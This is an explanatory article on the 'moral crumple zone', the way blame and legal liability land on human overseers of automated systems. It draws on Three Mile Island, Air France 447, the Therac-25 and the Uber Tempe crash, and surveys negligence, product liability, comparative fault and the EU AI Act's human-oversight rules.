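# Legal liability placed on human overseers and the moral crumple zone

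## What is a moral crumple zone?

A moral crumple zone is a role in an automated system in which a person takes the blame when the system fails, despite having had limited power to prevent the failure. The phrase comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whose *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses it for cases where people assign responsibility to "a human actor who had limited control" over what an automated system did. This person is usually the overseer, whose job is to watch the system or approve its output, and who has some power to step in.

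The metaphor comes from cars. Engineers design the front of a car to crumple in a collision, absorbing the force to protect the people inside. In Elish's moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, and perhaps legal penalties, while the technology appears sound.

Elish came to the idea through the history of the autopilot. She and Tim Hwang, a colleague at the research institute Data & Society, had reviewed decades of American litigation over automated flight. As machines took over more of the flying, the law kept treating the pilot as responsible. She then looked for the same mismatch in two famous accidents.

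### Three Mile Island, 1979

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve correctly opened to release it. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open instead of closing, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

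The operators did not know this because a light on their panel led them to think the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. No instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that nobody had seen a need for one, since the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the water level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which was rising. Their training had taught them to worry about overfilling, so when emergency pumps came on automatically and began pushing in about 1,000 gallons a minute, they cut the flow to under 100. The core overheated and partly melted.

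Interfering with the emergency pumps was a bad mistake. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The crew discounted the reading because a slight leak had kept that pipe hot for some time.

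But the commission also listed many problems the operators faced. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged the alarms ran over an hour and a half behind and jammed at one point. The most damning findings concern people outside the control room. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in an internal memo that if the plant had been at full power, the core could well have been uncovered. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told the power companies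 what operators should do.

The newspapers mostly emphasized human error. On 11 April the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press report opened with the operators, who had made a small accident much worse because they did not understand what the reactor was doing. It mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made this hard to understand.

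Elish thinks the official inquiry leaned the same way. She quotes its remark that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. In context the remark is fairer than she makes it sound. The President's Commission had just explained that by "people-related problems" it meant the whole system that builds, runs and regulates nuclear plants, not only the shortcomings of individuals. But the remark gets repeated without that explanation. Senator Gary Hart, opening the hearing that Congress printed as *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), listed design faults, executives and regulators along with the operators, then drily summed this up as "the equipment is fine; it is just the people running it that are flawed".

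The operators took the blame in the press, but the lawsuits were against the companies. About 2,000 people sought damages from the plant's former owners, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. A federal appeals court dismissed their cases in December 2003 because the plaintiffs had not shown that they received a large enough dose of radiation.

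### Air France Flight 447, 2009

Elish's other case is the crash of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, which fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. In Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), she had already called this crash the clearest example.

In an A330, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In ordinary conditions the computers block any input that would stall the aircraft, meaning that the wings would meet the air at so steep an angle that they lose lift. To do this, they rely on airspeed readings from external sensors called Pitot probes. At 2:10:05 that night, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The captain was on his rest break, so the two copilots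 suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand, and it hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later.

According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, no message on the crew's screens clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed, and no instrument showed the angle at which the wings were meeting the air. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, but neither copilot mentioned it.

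The warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, and it stopped when he pulled up. The investigators think that at least twice he responded to the warning by pulling up.

The crew could have saved the aircraft at first. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, and the cure for a stall is to point the nose down, which Elish describes as a fundamental principle of flying. But neither copilot had any in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing and had decided to replace that model of probe. The first aeroplane got its new probes on 30 May, two days before the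 crash.

The BEA states at the front of its report that its investigations do not apportion blame. Its summary of the accident nevertheless lists six events in order, and five of them are things the crew did or failed to do. The summary then lists training, displays and poor feedback from earlier incidents as factors that help explain those events. CNN's headline was "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly", and the story did not mention until its second half that Airbus knew about the icing.

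Elish's strongest explanation for why the failure looked like the pilots' rather than the machine's is the way regulators certify autopilots. They consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the human the specified time to take over. An autopilot that disengages in an emergency has therefore not malfunctioned, and no certificate covers the handover itself, so the pilot is the only component left that can fail. Elish compares this with the publicity for an earlier Airbus, the A320, in 1986, when an aviation expert promised that the computers would protect everyone aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Designers and regulators treat the automation as safer than the human, yet they expect the human to be safer once something goes wrong.

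The story fits the metaphor almost perfectly up to 2012, but it continued for another fourteen years. French investigating judges dropped the criminal case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, a higher court revived it in 2021, and a trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) found both guilty of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

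The court's summary of its reasons, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists many of the same failings as the BEA: the missing message, the missing training, and the earlier incidents that nobody acted on properly. The investigators had used these to explain the crew's errors, but the judges treated them as negligence by the companies. They held that a message explaining the fault in its first seconds would have let the crew react correctly, and they rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Daniele Lamy, who leads the victims' association and whose son died on the flight, said afterwards that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated", Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic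 Crash* (2026) reports.

The conviction is not final. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such matters, and Air France said it would do the same. Each fine equals only a few minutes of the company's revenue. Still, the ruling is awkward for the concept of the moral crumple zone, because in its clearest example a court has now held the companies responsible, 17 years after the crash.

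### When the manufacturer takes the blame

Elish gives the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, as an example of an automated system without a moral crumple zone. If a technician quickly typed a wrong series of commands, a software error could make the machine deliver radiation while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technician would then try again. There were six known accidents involving massive overdoses. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Fatal Radiation Dose in Therapy Attributed to Computer Mistake", and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

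One difference was timing. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form in the days just after a sudden, well-publicised accident, when reporters need a cause and investigators have not yet found one. The Therac-25 overdoses came to light slowly, and by the time the public heard of them, months of inquiry had put the fault with the manufacturer.

The technicians also could not tell that anything was wrong unless patients complained of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or the authority to fix it. The Air France pilots had enough information, in Elish's view, but years of automated flying had left them poorly prepared to use it. This implies that an overseer with partial information may be worse off than one with none, because people can say afterwards that the overseer should have known.

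Elish's remaining difference is that the Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the reactor and the airliner performed as designed. That seems right for the autopilot but is a stretch for Three Mile Island, where a jammed valve was central to the accident. The Therac-25 is also the only counterexample, and it differs from the other cases in several ways at once, so nobody can tell which differences mattered. Her conditions are reasonable guesses about where to look for moral crumple zones, but they would have to be tested against many more accidents to count as findings.

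### From newspapers to the law

Elish says explicitly that her article concerns cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and not legal liability, although her definition mentions "moral and legal responsibilities". The abstract for an earlier version, a 2016 conference talk, made a bolder claim. It appears on the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* and describes humans as "liability sponges" who bear legal as well as moral penalties. By 2019 she argued only that ideas about fault may influence the law through press coverage and official accident reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights. Both arguments are plausible, but her two cases do not establish either. The damages suits over Three Mile Island were against the owners, and the Paris judges reached a conclusion very different from the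 headlines of 2012.

To carry the idea over to liability, it helps to have a test that one can apply to a particular case. An overseer is in a moral crumple zone if three things are true:

- the overseer is formally responsible for the outcome;
- the overseer had limited knowledge, time or authority to prevent the harm;
- the overseer bears more of the consequences than those who had greater control.

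Formal responsibility is normally the easy part. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computers do. (How the law gets from such a rule to an actual penalty is a longer story.)

Limited control is harder to establish, because an overseer can have a button to press and still be in no condition to press it in time. Two findings about human attention help explain why. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available information. It can make a person miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an omission error) or follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary information (a commission error). The operators who trusted the valve light over the hot drain pipe made something very like an omission error. Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection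 of rare events during prolonged monitoring. The Air France crew noticed the autopilot's disconnection at once, so surprise and lack of practice explain what followed better than inattention does.

Who bears the consequences of an accident depends on which consequences one counts. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to others who can reward or punish it. Liability is one form of accountability, a legal duty to pay, be punished or be disciplined for a harm. Civil liability means compensating the person harmed. Criminal liability means that the state prosecutes and a court can impose a fine or a prison sentence. Disciplinary liability means that an employer can dismiss someone or a licensing body can take away their licence to work. One accident can lead to all three, against different parties and with different results. In 2009 Air France paid families €17,500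 for each victim, and the criminal conviction came 17 years later. Bad publicity is not a form of liability, though it may matter as much as a fine to an operator who wants to work again.

The founding cases therefore meet the test only in part. In the press coverage, the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 meet all three conditions. On civil damages, Three Mile Island fails the last condition, and on criminal liability, so does Flight 447 as long as the Paris ruling stands. The Therac-25 technicians fail that condition in every area. The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, tested the law more directly. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and within days the police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault but its safety driver might be.

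### Scapegoats, gaps and many hands

Elish says a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. Scapegoating takes only a person or a crowd who want somebody to blame, and they can pick someone with no connection to the harm. A moral crumple zone is part of how the system is set up. The certification rule for autopilots exposes the pilot to blame before the aircraft takes off, even if nobody bears the pilot any ill will. The overseer may also have made real mistakes, as both of the crews Elish discusses did, and so deserve some blame, but the share they receive is unfair.

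Philosophers also write about responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed, because no human had enough control over what it did or could have foreseen it. A moral crumple zone is close to the reverse, because somebody gets more blame than they should. The two are related because people dislike a harm with no culprit, and Elish suggests that they blame the operator when there seems to be a gap. In her cases the gap was largely an illusion, because managers, designers and regulators had all made identifiable mistakes.

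Those mistakes were harder to see because of what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in 1996, called the problem of many hands. When dozens of programmers, managers and executives contribute to a product, it is very difficult to say which of them is responsible for what it does. Her examples included the Therac-25. This problem explains why responsibility gets lost among the people who build and run a system, but not who gets blamed afterwards. With the Therac-25, the blame went to the manufacturer as a company. At Three Mile Island, it went first to the few people in the control room, whose actions that morning were far easier to describe than a warning memo that had led to no action for more than a year.

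## How does liability law arrive at the nearest human?

A plaintiff has to name a defendant, and the person closest to the accident is the easiest to find. Suppose a haulage company employs someone to sit behind the wheel of an automated truck and take over if it goes wrong. After three uneventful hours, the truck fails to brake for a stationary car, the overseer looks up too late, and a woman in the car suffers injuries that cost her $1,000,000. She can sue the overseer, the haulage company or the manufacturer of the driving system.

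An injured person's most obvious claim against the overseer is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. She has to prove that the overseer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage. These requirements stay the same when a computer is involved. *AI Assisted Decision Making and Emerging Tort Liability*, an article in the journal Colorado Lawyer, explains that courts apply the familiar tests even when a tool only gives advice, though defendants may argue that its recommendation dilutes their responsibility. Automation does change how easily a claimant can meet those tests, mostly to the overseer's disadvantage.

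### From duty to damage

An overseer's duty of care is rarely in doubt. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that the duty comes from a person's relationship to the victim, such as a driver's to other road users or a doctor's to a patient, and not from the use of AI. The overseer's job makes the duty even clearer, because the company hired this person to prevent this kind of crash. Software developers also have duties to build reliable software and tell users how to use it safely. But working out what those duties required of a particular team two years before the crash takes expert witnesses and many internal documents, while the overseer's duty is in the employment contract. Abungu (2026) wants courts to settle the duty question for AI agents with clear categories that favour claimants, and to leave detailed arguments about foreseeability for the later steps. That would mainly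 help people suing companies, since claimants seldom have trouble establishing an overseer's duty.

The vigilance decrement ought to matter when a court decides whether there was a breach. The standard of care is objective, and a good record does not excuse a lapse. A driver who has been careful for twenty years is still negligent if she looks away for two seconds. That rule is tolerable for ordinary driving, where steering and braking keep people reasonably alert. It is much harsher on someone whose only task is to watch a machine that almost never fails, because a normal person doing that task should be expected to lapse.

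A court could demand extraordinary attention from anyone who takes such a job, or it could expect only what an average person can manage after three quiet hours, and find no breach. The stricter standard would discourage people from using these systems, while the more realistic one would leave more victims without compensation from the overseer. Herbosch sees a compelling case for relaxing the standard slightly when people oversee repetitive, routine tasks, but I know of no rule that requires a court to do so.

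American judges often think about breach with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose the haulage company could halve its shifts for an extra $60 per trip, and this would cut the chance of a million-dollar crash by 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is $100 per trip, so the company is negligent if it keeps the long shifts. For the overseer, the precaution is looking at the road. After a crash, everybody knows which glance mattered, and missing it seems inexcusable because a single glance takes almost no effort. But three hours of unbroken attention is very hard and may be impossible, so the answer depends on whether the court considers the burden of the single glance or of the whole shift.

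Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, worries about this kind of hindsight. If nobody can define the burden of proper oversight, a court may reason backwards from the accident to a missing precaution. Htin also argues that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring a breach. The example is a clinician who must verify a tumour that software detected from patterns no human eye can see. But as Htin acknowledges, this clinician would not be negligent under the formula, because the burden of an impossible check is close to infinite. An overseer like the truck's is in more danger of being found negligent, because the effort that could have prevented the crash looks easy afterwards.

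Automated systems also record evidence that can be used against the people who oversee them. A doctor who dismisses a valid drug-interaction alert after ninety-nine useless ones is behaving much as other doctors would, but the software has logged the warning.

Causation is easier to prove against the overseer because the overseer had the last chance to intervene. A claimant can easily show that braking two seconds earlier would have prevented the crash, but showing that more training images of stationary cars would have prevented it takes research. Nor can the overseer escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted this particular malfunction, because the law generally requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and a collision clearly is. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* adds a psychological reason for concern. People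 who consider someone morally responsible for an outcome are also more likely to see that person as its cause, and a machine is a poor candidate for moral responsibility.

Still, an overseer can avoid liability if their inattention did not cause the harm. If the system disengages one second before impact and an alert person needs a second and a half to brake, the overseer's daydreaming made no difference, and the claim should fail however bad it looks on video.

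Automation affects the damage step least. But the need to show damage limits where negligence liability applies, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss. Someone denied a loan because a bank clerk accepted a bad algorithmic score without question may have no negligence claim against anybody. Overseers are most exposed to these claims when their machines can injure people or damage property.

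### The pilot in command

Regulators can shorten the argument by naming a responsible person in advance. The best-known example is a US federal aviation rule, 14 CFR 91.3, which makes the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft. According to eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the rule also makes the pilot "the final authority" over the aircraft's operation and lets the pilot break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The pilot therefore has real power along with the responsibility, unlike many overseers of AI systems.

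The rule gives a claimant a duty and a person to attach it to, whatever the autopilot was doing. It does not award damages or make the pilot solely responsible. Speciale and Venhuizen's *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* also points out that the regulations often leave open which of two pilots sharing a cockpit is in command.

Elish and Hwang's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015) traces how courts treated this responsibility as autopilots improved. In 1947 a US military aircraft flew itself from Newfoundland to England while, according to Time magazine, most of the crew played cards and read books. That July, an army fighter hit a small private plane over Wauseon, Ohio, killing both people in it. The fighter's pilot said he learned of the collision only after returning to base. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a US District Court judge attributed the accident to the failure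 to keep a proper lookout from the army plane, and said that those in charge of a plane "under robot control" had an "unavoidable" duty to keep one constantly.

Courts have also blamed pilots for leaving the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aeroplane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet, and the claimant blamed air traffic control. The court blamed the pilot, partly for not using an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In a 1981 case, another court blamed a pilot who flew into cloud without the autopilot and went into a spiral. Elish and Hwang conclude that the pilot is responsible for using the autopilot, for not using it, for using it badly, and for acting on wrong information from it. Herbosch expects something similar with AI, where failing to use a system that outperforms people could become negligent.

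Manufacturers occasionally lost. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft's maker because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned at the point of disengagement. Such evidence rarely survives a crash. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that claimants now almost never win against autopilot makers, though this was the lawyers' impression, not a count of cases.

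The certification standard also helps manufacturers. For small aircraft, US guidance assumes that pilots start to correct a malfunction within three seconds of recognising it during climb, cruise or descent, and within one second during manoeuvres or an approach. Elish and Hwang could find no studies supporting these figures.

Elish and Hwang's history is good evidence that courts kept the pilot's conduct at the centre of the case, but weaker evidence that pilots paid damages, because it covers only a handful of reported American decisions and the defendant was often someone else. In the Ohio case it was the US government, and in *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968) it was the airline. In *Nelson*, the autopilot threw the plane into a sudden manoeuvre and injured a passenger, a day after mechanics had replaced one of its components. The appeals court held that the airline had to prove the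 cause was unknown and unpreventable. Elish and Hwang call this strict liability, meaning liability that does not depend on proving carelessness, but they describe a reversed burden of proof. Under either rule, the passenger did not have to prove that the pilot was careless.

When a motorist relies on automation, there is no airline to sue. In *State v. Packin* (1969), a driver appealed against a speeding conviction in the Superior Court of New Jersey, arguing that his cruise control had been driving. He had just had it repaired, set it to the limit of 50 miles per hour, and then did not look at the speedometer. Police radar caught him at 69. The court held that a motorist who hands the car to an automatic device is still driving it. It distinguished the case of a Minnesota driver who ran a flashing signal because his brakes failed without warning. That driver had no opportunity to correct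 the fault, whereas Packin "had but to touch the brake".

This distinction is sensible and resembles the question of control that defines a moral crumple zone, but it equates having a brake with having control. That is fair to a man who could have glanced at his speedometer, but less fair to someone who must notice one dangerous second in three hours.

### How makers pass responsibility on

A manufacturer can warn users of a danger. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1962), a passenger plane had flown into a mountain, and the claimant argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot with an unguarded switch. The manufacturer, Bendix, had warned in its manual that this could happen. The court decided that the design included a guard of sorts, because the equipment warned of a negligent flick of the switch.

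A warning such as "Check all output before relying on it" is easy for a developer to write but can take overseers thousands of hours to follow. Once it is in the manual, a claimant can use it as evidence of what a careful overseer would have done. Developers have to warn people about their systems' errors, so nobody can fault them for including it. But Herbosch notes that too many warnings worsen alert fatigue, the tendency to stop noticing alarms that are usually wrong.

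Terms of use, by contrast, bind only the people who accept them, and the woman in the car never accepted any. But a contract between the haulage company and the maker can cap the damages the maker owes or require the company to reimburse the maker. Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, argues that such limits distance the makers of AI from the harm and make victims less likely to recover compensation. Consumers have more protection from these limits than businesses do. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of sales law in nearly every US state, a clause limiting damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable.

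Makers can also argue that the overseer's mistake was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so extraordinary that it replaces the original fault as the legal cause of the harm. This argument succeeded in *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), a case that did not involve automation. An oil tanker broke loose from its mooring off Hawaii. The captain got it clear of immediate danger, then failed to plot its position properly and ran it aground. The US Supreme Court let stand a finding that the captain's errors were the sole legal cause, so Exxon recovered nothing for the ship from the companies that made and operated the mooring.

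The argument is harder to make about an overseer who stopped paying attention, because courts do not usually treat foreseeable carelessness as a superseding cause. A maker puts a human in the loop because it expects the machine to fail sometimes, and decades of research make it predictable that the human will sometimes miss the failure. The Paris appeal court rejected a related defence in the Flight 447 case when it refused to treat the pilots' errors as the only cause.

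Under the learned intermediary rule, American makers of drugs and medical devices have a duty to warn the clinician, not the patient, on the theory that the clinician can weigh the risks for each patient. If the maker warned the clinician adequately, the patient cannot claim a failure to warn, and the clinician is the obvious remaining defendant. If the warning was inadequate, the patient usually still has to show that a better one would have changed the clinician's decision. The rule does not block a claim that the product itself was defective. It also makes less sense for software whose reasoning the clinician cannot inspect, because the clinician is then poorly placed to weigh the risks.

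### Who ends up paying

Product liability is the main way to hold the maker liable. Herbosch describes two common tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was as safe as consumers would expect. The other is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, often judged by comparing it with a safer alternative. If a $200 camera could have detected that the truck's overseer was not watching and sounded an alarm, leaving it out may be a defect. A warning protected the maker in 1962, but it does not necessarily do so now. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

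Elish and Hwang feared that a system that performs exactly as designed would count as free of defects, leaving the operator liable. Design-defect law partly addresses this, because the design itself can be defective. But the law doesn't demand perfection, so one wrong output does little to prove a defect. Claimants may also have to argue that software is a product, though the EU has settled this question by extending its product liability rules to software. Herbosch suggests treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect, so that victims would normally not have to prove the developer was careless, but concedes that no established case law does this.

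The haulage company is an easier target. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. To use this route, the claimant must prove that the overseer was negligent, so the court finds the overseer at fault and the company pays the damages. The claimant can instead sue the company for its own negligence, such as the three-hour shifts, which takes more evidence but need not involve blaming the overseer.

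In theory, the company can often then recover the money from its employee. In 1957 the House of Lords allowed an English employer's insurer to recover damages from a lorry driver who had injured his own father at work. The result was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to pursue such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. German labour courts scale the employee's share to the degree of fault, and an employee who was only slightly negligent pays nothing. California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Even where the law protects employees less, suing an overseer who earns an ordinary wage is seldom worth the legal fees.

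Insurance covers much of the rest. None of this helps people who oversee a machine for themselves rather than for an employer, most obviously private drivers, who may carry very little insurance. Some US states require as little as $25,000 of coverage per injured person.

### Dividing a million dollars

Comparative fault divides responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage. Suppose, leaving the employer aside for now, that a jury finds the truck's overseer 70% at fault and the maker 30%, close to the 67% and 33% that a Florida jury assigned to the driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). How much the injured woman can collect depends on whether liability is several, meaning each defendant owes only its own share, or joint and several, meaning each owes the whole amount until she has received it.

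| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Most she can collect from the overseer | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Most she can collect from the maker | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her total if both can pay | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her total if the overseer has only $50,000 | $350,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under joint and several liability, a maker that pays more than its $300,000 can claim the excess from the overseer, but that claim is worth nothing if the overseer has no money. When the overseer cannot pay, the victim bears the loss under several liability, and the maker bears it under joint and several liability. Arizona, where the Uber crash happened, mostly uses several liability. Texas generally makes a defendant liable for the whole amount only if that defendant is more than 50% at fault. In this example that would be the overseer, who is least able to pay.

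Including the employer changes the result. The haulage company is vicariously liable for the overseer's $700,000, so if it is solvent the woman gets her $1,000,000 under either rule. Several liability also gives the maker a strong reason to emphasise the overseer's mistakes, because each percentage point that moves from the maker to the overseer saves the maker $10,000, whether or not anybody collects it from the overseer.

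If the overseer instead suffers the $1,000,000 injury and sues the maker, with the same split of fault, recovery depends on the state. Under pure comparative fault, which California and New York use, the overseer recovers the maker's 30%, or $300,000. Many other states bar claimants who are more than half at fault, so the overseer recovers nothing there, but would recover $500,000 if 50% at fault. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still follow the older rule that almost any fault by the claimant defeats a negligence claim.

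An overseer hurt at work would normally receive workers' compensation regardless of fault. In exchange, American employees usually cannot sue their employer, and the payments do not cover pain and suffering. A private driver does not have workers' compensation to fall back on.

### What stays personal

An employer can pay an overseer's damages, but it cannot serve a prison sentence or hold a licence for them. In October 2009 two Northwest Airlines pilots flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis because they were busy with their laptops. Nobody was hurt, but within a week the Federal Aviation Administration had revoked both men's licences. After the Tempe crash, as Htin notes, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

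Criminal liability has a higher threshold than a claim for damages, and prosecutors have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, defines criminal negligence as failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the failure is a gross deviation from reasonable care. Recklessness means consciously disregarding such a risk. In England, manslaughter by gross negligence requires a serious and obvious risk of death, and a breach of duty so bad that the jury considers it criminal. Minor traffic offences are different, so New Jersey could convict Packin of speeding without showing that he meant to speed.

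For the truck's overseer, drifting off after three dull hours sounds like ordinary negligence at most. Watching a film on a phone could well be a gross deviation, and ignoring a collision alarm to finish a message looks reckless. Htin treats the Tempe driver's alleged streaming of a television show as an example of the vigilance decrement, but this stretches the term. The decrement affects people who are trying to keep watch, and a prosecutor will describe picking up a phone as a choice.

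An individual is often easier to convict than a company, both because large companies have better lawyers and because these definitions concern one person's conduct and state of mind. The overseer's conduct may be on video. A company's failings may consist of a schedule that one manager drew up, a warning that another did not pass on and a safety feature that an engineer removed. Three people's moderate carelessness does not add up to gross carelessness by one person. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is generally guilty of a crime like homicide only if its board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Under the UK's corporate manslaughter law, the way senior management ran things must have been a substantial part of a gross breach.

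In France, by contrast, the law has since 2000 required a more serious fault than ordinary negligence to convict an individual who contributed to a death only indirectly. Ordinary negligence is still enough to convict a company. Airbus and Air France stood trial in the Flight 447 case, but none of their managers did.

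## Do human-oversight rules make the overseer liable?

Pilots and drivers had legal responsibilities long before their work was automated, but many overseers of AI systems have jobs that exist only because a regulation requires human oversight. The most detailed such regulation is the European Union's AI Act. It places no duties or fines on employees who oversee a system, but it requires employers to assign oversight to particular people and keep the system's logs. Other laws can then impose consequences for what those people did.

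### Who owes what under the AI Act

The Act's oversight rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people for jobs or loans. The rules bind providers, which develop an AI system or place it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use the system professionally.

*Article 14* of the Act, as currently worded in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Providers can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

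*Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", make sure that staff follow the provider's instructions, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Under both articles, organisations owe duties to the overseer.

The fines follow the same pattern. Under the Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), penalties apply to infringements by "operators", a defined term that covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, such as importers. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

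The Act's definition of a deployer includes individuals, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) state that employees who act within an organisation's procedures and under its control are not deployers. The guidelines are not binding and concern a different part of the Act, but the definition is the same throughout. Self-employed people can be deployers. A freelance recruiter who screens applicants with a high-risk system, for example, is both the deployer and the overseer, so she would have to pay the fine herself.

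None of these oversight duties apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

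The same regulation weakened a training duty that had applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Once Article 26 applies, overseers of high-risk systems will still be entitled to the necessary training.

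Nobody has settled what "necessary" means. The European Commission promised separate guidance on the duties of providers and deployers in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). Levitina argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024) that EU law does too little about the quality of oversight and about how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

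Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, while the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. They think courts could plausibly read Article 26 as giving deployers a matching duty. They also see a considerable risk that providers will just notify overseers that the bias exists. Such a notice could count against an overseer without reducing her workload.

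### From a refused loan to a disciplinary hearing

Suppose that in 2028 a bank uses a new AI system to assess loan applications, and a credit officer has to approve every refusal. The system recommends refusing a man because it has confused him with somebody who defaulted on a debt. A letter in his file shows the mistake. The officer has 240 files to review in an eight-hour day, or two minutes each. She makes a commission error by approving the refusal after 40 seconds without opening the letter. The man cannot buy the flat he had reserved and loses an €8,000 deposit.

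The applicant can complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act. The authority could ask whether two minutes per file amounts to "necessary support", and under the Act it could fine the bank but not the officer. The applicant would get nothing from the fine, because the Act does not create a right to compensation.

For that he would probably turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It requires personal data to be accurate and lets people claim compensation from the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use their data. Here the controller is the bank. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the EU Court of Justice held that a controller does not avoid liability simply by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake, so the bank cannot escape liability just by blaming the officer.

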